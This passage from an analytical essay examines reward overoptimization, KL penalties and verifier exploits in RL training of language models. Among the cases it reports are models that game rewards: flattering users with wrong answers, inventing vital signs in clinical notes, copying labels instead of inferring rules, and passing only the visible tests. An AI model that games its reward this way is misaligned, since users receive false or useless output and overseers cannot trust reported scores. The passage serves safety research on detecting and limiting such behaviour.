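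One limit comes from the budget of K nats, which allows selection from roughly e^K responses. The best of n normal draws is about σ · √(2 · ln n) above average, so the best of these responses is about σ · √(2K) above average. The other limit comes from the comparisons, which involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them relevant to the prompt. Even someone who knew the true reward of every relevant response could do no better than choose the best of them.

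Raising the KL budget above ln(1 + 2pM) therefore can't increase the maximum gain. If p is 0.01, this threshold is 2.6 nats for 600 comparisons and 8.7 nats for 300,000. With 500 times as much data, the threshold is a little over three times as high and the maximum gain is less than twice as large.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted gain with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and, for each proxy, found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, but √(ln M) fit the larger proxies better. Reweighting the samples exponentially instead of choosing the best one gave similar results.

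The experiments don't directly test the advice about the KL budget, because the fits are to the height of the peak, not the distance at which it occurs. They also involved no policy training and no human preferences. The theory explains why the gain levels off, but not why the gold reward falls. In the construction that reaches the predicted scaling, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons. The expected true reward then equals the expected proxy reward, so more optimization never lowers either. But real reward models give some unfamiliar responses high scores that the data don't justify.

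Collecting new labels during training can address this. Gao and colleagues consider a developer who trains in k rounds and collects fresh comparisons from the current policy before each one. If the fitted constants stay the same and the distances d add up, the total gain is k times the gain from a single round that covers 1/k of the distance. Two rounds would then double the highest gold reward and quadruple the KL divergence at which it occurs. This implies that the safe distance from the original base policy depends on how recently someone labeled the policy's answers. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and they caution that it must break down for large k.

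### Labeling the answers that optimization will favor

Which answers people label also matters. A judge can be accurate on nearly everything the base policy writes and still greatly overrate a few rare answers. Labels on ordinary answers seldom reveal such an error, and the reweighting formula then makes the overrated answers much more common. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues propose choosing the answers to label with this kind of error in mind (*How to post-train on a surrogate*, 2026).

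Their method, envelope sampling, starts with all the reward functions within some distance of the current judge. Each has its own optimal policy under a KL penalty. The method gives each answer the highest probability that any of these policies assigns to it, then rescales the results to sum to one. With their definition of distance, this amounts to sampling from the current judge's optimal policy with extra weight on that policy's rarer answers. Experts label a sample from this distribution, and the developer uses the labels to correct the judge before the final training.

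Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this on flattery, in a setting simple enough to calculate exactly. A language model answered trivia questions after the user said they believed a wrong answer, and it could give only the correct answer or the user's. The judge rewarded agreement with the user. The base model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Under the optimal policy for a KL penalty of strength 0.25, this rose to 37.7%, a change that can require a KL divergence from the base model of as little as 0.67 nats.

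They then corrected the judge on the answers they had labeled. With 256 labels on the base model's own answers, the error rate after optimization was still above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct and labeling them did nothing to expose the judge's mistake. With the same penalty and base model, but 256 labels from envelope sampling, the error rate was 2.1%, lower than the base model's. Labeling every possible answer at least once took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 with the base model.

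In a more realistic test, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. A larger model scored the notes for completeness, with instructions to reward recording vital signs such as blood pressure. A note could therefore score higher by including measurements that nobody had taken. Another language model, standing in for a physician, labeled eight notes, and a separate model used those labels to rewrite the judge's instructions. Dandapanthula and colleagues then trained the note-writing model with DPO.

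| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labeling base-model notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labeling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The original judge's completeness score rose in both cases. A reader can check each note against the conversation and find measurements that were never mentioned, so this experiment also shows an off-path action, which a falling gold curve does not. With envelope sampling, invented vital signs became slightly rarer than before training. Quality improved by only 0.007, so the labels prevented a decline but produced little improvement.

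## How close current training stays, and which exploits still appear

The reply from closeness assumes that training keeps the optimized policy near its base. In the overoptimization experiments, researchers chose the KL penalty and measured how far the policy moved from its base. Many developers of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, have since made the penalty very small or dropped it. Their models may stay close anyway, and the exploits they learn may already have been likely under the base policy, but both claims need evidence.

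### The KL term in reasoning training

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a model called R1-Zero with GRPO directly from a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning. The reward combined checks of the final answer and the format. The KL coefficient was 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, or 25 times during the 10,400-step run. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

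A coefficient of 0.001 makes the penalty very weak. If a correct answer earns one point, that point offsets the penalty on 1,000 nats of divergence. Overcoming even Carlsmith's invented surplus of 2^100 to one would take a reward advantage of only about 0.07 points. GRPO weakens the penalty further by dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group. For a pass-or-fail check, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the reward relative to the penalty. These figures describe what the objective permits, and actual training may diverge far less. But after the first 400 steps, the penalty no longer measured distance from the pretrained model.

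DeepSeek also loosened the limit on each update. When it trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, it set GRPO's clip ratio to 10 instead of the usual 0.2 in the first RL stage. A token's probability could therefore rise to 11 times its value at sampling before the clip took effect. According to DeepSeek, a lower setting cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one risked instability.

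These choices fit DeepSeek's stated aim. It skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero because it suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. DeepSeek thus treated similarity to human writing, which the reply from closeness relies on for safety, partly as an obstacle.

Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University removed the KL term in *DAPO* (2025). They explain that RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far from the initial model, but a model learning long chains of reasoning can diverge a lot from its starting point, so the restriction "is not necessary." This is a reason to think the penalty gets in the way of learning to reason, but it doesn't address whether the penalty was also preventing something harmful.

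They also raised the upper clip limit from 0.2 to 0.28, because the usual limit holds back rare tokens. A token with a 1% probability can rise only to 1.2% before the usual limit takes effect, and responses in their early runs became nearly identical. If a token's probability rose by the full amount after every batch, it would need about 22 batches to go from 1% to 50% under the old limit and 16 under the new one. Their model, trained from Qwen2.5-32B, scored 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's run on the same base, in half as many steps. Their step-by-step comparison covers five other changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the penalty.

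*UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the KL term. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) also leaves out GRPO's KL term when training agents, so the practice isn't confined to math.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) disagrees. It argues that dropping the KL penalty makes sense for a base model that has had no supervised fine-tuning, but that a model which already reasons coherently benefits from keeping it. In its experiments, a small penalty stabilized training and kept responses varied, and the paper says it also helps prevent overfitting to "spurious reward signals." But the coefficient was only 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek's. Even so, in long runs the KL term came to dominate the objective and the policy nearly stopped changing, so the researchers replaced the reference with a recent policy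 whenever validation scores fell or stopped improving.

Researchers still move the reference during training. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), published in October, compares fixed and moving references for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. With a coefficient of 0.01, the paper's own method, GGPO, averaged 33.0% on five benchmarks with a fixed reference, in a single run, and 46.6% when the reference moved every 160 updates. For GRPO, the choice made almost no difference (42.6% and 42.4%). A fixed reference can therefore lower scores, though not with every algorithm.

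| | Starting model | KL coefficient | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | None | None |
| NVIDIA's model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.0001 | Replaced when progress stalled |
| GGPO | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.01 | Replaced every 160 updates |

Singhal and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.04 and a fixed reference policy in their main RLHF runs. The coefficients aren't strictly comparable because the rewards differ in scale, but the direction of change is clear.

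Closed developers reveal much less. DAPO says that OpenAI's blog post on o1, an early reasoning model, and DeepSeek's report both conceal key technical details, though the version of DeepSeek's report now available contains the settings above. Outsiders therefore can't check the second premise of the reply from closeness for closed models, even partially by looking up a coefficient. The open reports are mostly from 2025 and some concern small models, so they are weak evidence about what the largest developers do now.

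### Guarding the reward instead of the distance

Developers who weaken the KL term still worry about reward hacking, but they mostly respond by changing the reward. DeepSeek didn't use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them during large-scale RL. It did use them for general requests, which it couldn't check automatically. It had found that longer training on preference rewards may lead to reward hacking, so it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second RL stage, in effect applying early stopping to one part of the reward. DeepSeek also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the preference data, much as Singhal and colleagues did.

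R1-Zero's reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The reward ignored readability, and the weak penalty of 0.001 with a moving reference didn't preserve it. This probably isn't reward hacking, since nothing suggests that mixing languages fooled the answer check. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language and accepted slightly lower performance.

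NVIDIA's researchers saw something similar in their third run, when responses suddenly grew longer because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. To deal with this, they penalized responses that didn't end properly. The DAPO team rewrote its math problems so that every answer was an integer, which made the program reading the answers less likely to misjudge them.

These precautions are sensible, and they match the earlier experiments, in which better information about quality helped more than limiting distance alone. They also show that developers now trust verifiable rewards, which *Scaling Up RL* describes as free of the vulnerabilities of learned reward models. If that were true, there would be little need to stay close to the base policy, because a higher proxy score would always mean more correct answers.

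### Closeness without a penalty

A defender of closeness can reply that RL keeps a policy near its base even without an explicit penalty for moving away. The best evidence comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on math, science questions and tool use, using either supervised examples or RL with GRPO. The RL runs used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. As the RL models improved on the new task, their scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed, while the supervised models lost older abilities. RL also matched supervised fine-tuning on the new task with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model.

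To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science task. Two learned from the model's own samples and two from a fixed set of outside examples. Within each pair, only one method also used wrong answers as negative examples. The methods that learned from the model's own samples stayed closer to the base, with or without negative examples. This fits the earlier point that RL can reinforce only what the model samples, whereas an outside example can pull the model toward text it would almost never write.

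*Retaining by Doing* (2025) independently found that GRPO moves a model less than supervised fine-tuning does and causes less forgetting. The correlation between KL divergence and lost performance was 0.52, which means a straight line explains about 27% of the variation. The link was tighter in Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model experiments, where a quadratic curve in KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

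Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a theorem that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the policy closest to the base among all those that always pass. If the model can represent any distribution, this is the base policy with the rejected responses removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up.

The closest policy that always passes can still be far from the base policy. By the earlier ln(1/p) formula, where p is now the pass rate, a model that passes half the time has to move 0.69 nats, while one that passes once in 10,000 attempts has to move 9.2. The theorem also doesn't protect against a faulty verifier, because the share of passing attempts that are hacks is the same in the closest policy as in the base policy.

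Ordinary gradient ascent doesn't exactly reach this closest policy either. In the earlier example with separate logits, it ended with 1.9% hacks when it started from one mix and 97.1% when it started from the reverse mix. Both results are 1.47 nats from their base policies, so a developer who knew only that RL had stayed close couldn't tell them apart.

The measure that best predicted forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' work, KL(π₀ ‖ π), is poorly suited to finding new exploits. It is the divergence in the opposite direction and averages over the base policy's responses, so it rises sharply when the trained model stops doing something the base did often. If an exploit goes from 0.01% to 50% of responses, this divergence is only 0.69 nats, compared with 3.9 nats in the usual direction. A model can keep its old abilities almost intact while using a new exploit in half its responses on one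 task.

RL's Razor strengthens the reply's second premise by showing that a policy can stay close to its base without the penalty. But its language-model experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model, and Shenfeld and colleagues say that the behavior of much larger models is unknown. DeepSeek and NVIDIA also trained for long enough that they found it useful to move the reference policy repeatedly.

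### Whether RL goes beyond the base model

If RL only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent, training can't find solutions that the base model couldn't already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained by RL with verifiable rewards solved more problems than their base models on a single attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on math, coding and visual reasoning. On one math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version at k = 128.

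On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the RL model could. In Yue and colleagues' own training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training set rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. They had removed the KL term from their runs. Adding a KL penalty of 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising if one expects the penalty to preserve the base model's range.

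These results give some numerical support to the argument from closeness. If the base policy has an even chance of solving a problem within 1,024 attempts, it succeeds on about one attempt in 1,500, and a policy that always solves the problem need be only 7.3 nats away. Training can therefore produce the improvements that Yue and colleagues observed while staying fairly close to the base policy, but it can also produce any exploit that the base policy finds once in 1,500 attempts.

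The actual distance may be much larger. Yue and colleagues measured perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts each token on average, and found that the base model predicted the RL model's responses about as well as its own more likely responses. But the test covered only two problems, and small differences per token can add up over a long response. For example, if an 8,000-token response has a perplexity of 1.1 under the trained model and 1.2 under the base model, the difference is 0.087 nats per token, or about 700 nats in total. Most of that could come from harmless changes in wording.

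Yue and colleagues also checked whether right answers came from valid reasoning, which is close to asking whether the gain was on-path. They read the solutions to the hardest school-level math problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning on 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model did on 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were five of six and four of six. The samples are tiny, and a problem counted if it had even one valid solution, so the check doesn't measure what share of rewarded answers rested on bad reasoning.

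The strongest reply to Yue and colleagues comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They built a task in which a program can check every step. A small model first learned to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". In RL, it had to reduce a long string to a single letter. It earned the reward if its steps had the right format and its last letter was correct, even if the steps broke the rules. On harder problems, applying the basic rules one at a time took more than the 256 tokens allowed, so the model could succeed only by taking shortcuts.

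Some shortcuts validly combined several rules into one step, while others were wrong. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Abdulsalam and colleagues report that after RL, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It first got better at the basic rules, then began to combine them at around 5,000 training iterations, and by about 12,500 it used combined steps more often than basic ones. A related result held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on a task of simplifying logic circuits.

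Prolonged training alone doesn't settle the dispute. NVIDIA reported gains of 14.7% on math and 54.8% on logic puzzles over its starting model, but these are single-attempt scores, which both sides expect to rise. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained on a mixture of easier and harder problems, which may be the more important difference. If a solution combines three steps and the model produces each with a probability of 1%, the whole solution appears once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 50%, it appears once in eight. So if RL can reinforce the parts separately, it doesn't need to sample the complete strategy at the start.

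This weakens the argument that exotic exploits are too rare for training to find, since an exploit with several parts could arise in the same way. Here, though, RL mostly learned valid shortcuts. A comparison method that copied the model's successful attempts produced many more wrong steps, because GRPO also uses the failed attempts at the same problem. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and a wrong step appears in one success and six failures. Copying the successes reinforces the wrong step, but GRPO makes it less common because the step appears in 25% of successes and 50% of failures.

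In the experiment, RL took the model well beyond its base policy, and the model still mostly stayed on the intended causal path. This is evidence against the counting argument, and closeness to the base policy doesn't explain it. But the result depends on wrong steps usually leading to wrong answers. The target letter was not in the model's input, so a false step was unlikely to lead to it. If a shortcut passed the verifier every time, it would appear only among the successes, and comparing successes with failures would reinforce it.

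### Exploits in models that began as pretrained policies

Some verifiers do accept such shortcuts. Moya and colleagues describe a study by Helff and colleagues (2026) on inductive reasoning, where models had to infer a general rule from labeled examples. RLVR models often skipped the rule and listed each example's label. The verifier accepted this because it checked only whether a response gave the right labels for the examples in the prompt.

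Suppose the examples in a prompt label 2, 4 and 8 "yes" and 3 and 7 "no". The model is meant to work out that even numbers get "yes". It can earn the same reward by listing the five labels, but that list is useless for labeling 10. A verifier that tried each answer on new numbers would reject the list. Starting from a pretrained model seems unlikely to prevent this exploit, since copying labels from a prompt is easy and looks nothing like the bizarre behavior that staying close to the pretrained policy is supposed to exclude.

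Other verifiers have different weaknesses. Li and colleagues cite work on language-model judges that accept meaningless symbols or stock opening phrases as correct answers, and on test suites that accept programs passing only the visible tests. They also describe a disagreement over whether the trained model inherits exploits from the base model or RL amplifies them.

One piece of evidence for inheritance is Zhang's (2026) preregistered comparison of weak and strengthened test suites for code, which suggests that the wrong programs a trained model writes are ones its base model already wrote. Plesner and colleagues (2026) found that validation reward fell by no more than one point when they made a verifier wrong up to 20% of the time. Rad and colleagues (2026) concluded that such errors change how long training takes but not its final result, as long as the verifier accepts correct answers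 more often than incorrect ones.

By contrast, Egashira and colleagues (2026) found that systematic verifier errors can delay training, halt its progress or make it collapse, depending on the pattern of errors. Differences in that pattern may explain much of the disagreement. As in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, an error that a model can exploit on every problem, such as accepting a list of labels, probably does more harm than scattered errors.

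Khalifa and colleagues (2026) found that RL amplifies hacks that a model acquired during earlier fine-tuning, and that a trace of contaminated data is enough to start the process. This bears on the reply's first premise, that the base policy learned its behavior from human writing. RL often starts from a policy that has since had other training, and a KL penalty measured from that policy includes whatever it learned there in the baseline. If fine-tuning leaves a hack in 1% of responses, the hack needs a reward advantage of only about 4.6β to become as common as ordinary behavior. With DeepSeek's coefficient, that is less than 0.005 points.

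In the Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, where reward hacking in production training led to broader misalignment, the model had a similar head start. The researchers told it about the hacks beforehand, through synthetic documents or its prompt, and then trained it on real coding environments. The study is good evidence that such environments contain rewards a language model can exploit, but weaker evidence that a model would have found the same exploits as readily without this preparation.

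All these models began as pretrained policies, so a pretrained starting point alone doesn't keep the optimizer on the intended causal path. Whether a strict KL limit would have kept it there depends on how common each exploit was before RL and how far the policy had moved by the time the exploit became established. In Zhang's case, the base model already wrote the wrong programs, so a limit would at best have kept them from becoming more common. A limit could help more against a rarer exploit, but it would also restrict what the model is supposed to learn.

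This trade-off can be severe. Suppose a base policy solves 40% of its reasoning problems correctly, and on another kind of problem it uses an exploit once in 1,000 responses. Raising the solve rate to 90% requires a KL divergence from the base policy of at least 0.55 nats on the reasoning problems. If the same limit applies to the other kind, the exploit can rise to about 14% of responses there. Holding the exploit to 1% requires a limit of 0.014 nats, under which the model could solve no more than about 48% of the reasoning problems. A developer who wanted most of the improvement in reasoning would therefore have to set a limit loose enough for the exploit to become common, unless the reward distinguished correct solutions from the exploit.
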